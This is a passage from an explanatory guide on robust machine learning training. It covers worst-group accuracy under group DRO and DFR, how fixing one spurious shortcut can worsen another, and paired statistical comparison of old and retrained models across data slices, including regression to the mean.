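| Task and misleading cue | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| Cars, background and nearby object | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
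| Hair colour, sex | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Dogs, scenery (harder version) | 34.1% | 40.2% | 44.1% |

Such gains often come with lower average accuracy. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports that average accuracy with DFR was 78.9% on a chest X-ray dataset, compared with 88.6% for standard training, and 91.2% on hair colour, compared with 95.0%. On the bird dataset, average accuracy rose. On tabular data, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% for group DRO across five benchmarks and 73.7% for its own method, so the choice between methods matters less there than finding the cause of the errors.

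Training for the worst group also protects only the groups the team has named. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows that it does not directly control the error of an unnamed group, which can end up higher than under standard training. This training does not prepare the model for changes within a group either. In tests for *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of bird species in the smallest groups changed.

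### Fixing one weakness can expose another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset of city and country car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. In training, each shortcut matches the car's type 95% of the time. With standard training, accuracy fell by 14.6 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.3 points when only the object was, and by 68.5 points when both were.

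With labels for the background only, group DRO reduced the drop for misleading backgrounds to 4.2 points but increased the drop for misleading objects to 26.9. Across the four methods tested this way, fixing one shortcut made the drop from the other 1.2 to 3.9 times as large. With labels for both shortcuts, group DRO reduced both drops, though accuracy on pictures with the usual mix of backgrounds and objects fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

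Alavi explains the effect with a simple model in which each clue adds to or subtracts from a score, and the prediction is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the bird itself adds 1.5, the background adds or subtracts 2, and a watermark adds or subtracts 1. For a picture with a misleading background and a helpful watermark, the total is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the model gets it right. If retraining removes the watermark's influence and nothing replaces it, the total falls to −0.5 and the model gets the picture wrong. For pictures in which both clues mislead, the total rises from −1.5 to −0.5, so the worst group gets closer to being right while another group gets worse.

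Photographs of birds followed the same pattern. After Alavi removed the watermark's influence, accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% to 85.8%, but accuracy on pictures where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Removing the background's influence as well raised the worst group to 98.2%. A team that tracks only the worst group would therefore see steady progress and miss the temporary drop on the other pictures.

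### Comparing the old and new models

The team should compare the two models on records not used in the search, the confirmation or the retraining. It subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each record, as Chung and colleagues do, and averages the differences within each slice. The usual standard error for a mean loss applies to these differences.

Suppose the telephone company tests both models on 400 new customers in months 11 to 15. The old model gets 100 of them wrong and the new model gets 84 wrong. The new model corrects 34 of the old mistakes and makes 18 new ones. Error has fallen by 4 points, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 7.5 points. If the company had treated the two results as separate samples, the interval would have run from a fall of 9.8 points to a rise of 1.8, leaving the improvement uncertain. The paired comparison is more precise because customers whom both models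 get right, or both get wrong, add no noise. It also shows the 18 new mistakes, which can't be seen from the error rates alone.

Retraining also involves chance, since the model's starting weights and the order of the training records can change the result. Training the new model several times shows whether an improvement comes from the method or from one lucky run.

Before looking at any results, the team should list the slices it wants to protect and set a limit on how much the error may increase in them. The list should include large customer groups, legally protected groups, and slices similar to the one the team is trying to fix. The new model passes if the upper end of the interval for the change in error is below the limit in every listed slice.

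Showing that retraining hasn't made a slice much worse takes more data than teams may expect. If the old and new models are equally accurate, but one is right and the other wrong on 10% of records, a slice needs about 314 records for an 80% chance of showing that its error has risen by less than 5 points. For a limit of 2 points, it needs about 1,960. The team doesn't have to correct for multiple tests, because the new model must pass all of them, but a good model is more likely to fail at least one test when there are many slices. With 10 independent slices and an 80% chance of passing each, a model that is no worse on any slice would pass all 10 tests only 11% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all 10 to 80% takes about 630 records per slice at the 5-point limit.

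The list can't include slices that nobody thought of. A search on the differences in loss can find them, but its findings need to be confirmed on a separate dataset.

### Why a weak slice seems to recover by itself

The search picks slices for their high measured error, so that error is usually inflated. It tends to be lower on new records even if the model hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

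In the earlier example, a slice with a true error rate of 15% had a measured error of 18.3% on average when the analyst reported it. If the team then retrains the model without improving it, the new model's error on fresh records from that slice will still average 15%. Comparing the two figures will make it look as if retraining reduced the error by more than three percentage points.

Comparing the old and new models on the original evaluation set tends to overstate the improvement on the slice. The search picked the slice partly because the old model happened to make more mistakes than usual on those records. A new model that is equally good overall will make some of its mistakes on different records, so it will tend to look better on the slice. The confirmation set has a milder form of the same bias, because the slice was confirmed only if the old model did badly on it there too.

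On fresh records, the old model's error also falls back to its true level, so the difference between the models is a fair estimate of the effect of retraining. The team can set these records aside at the start of the audit or label new ones while the new model trains.
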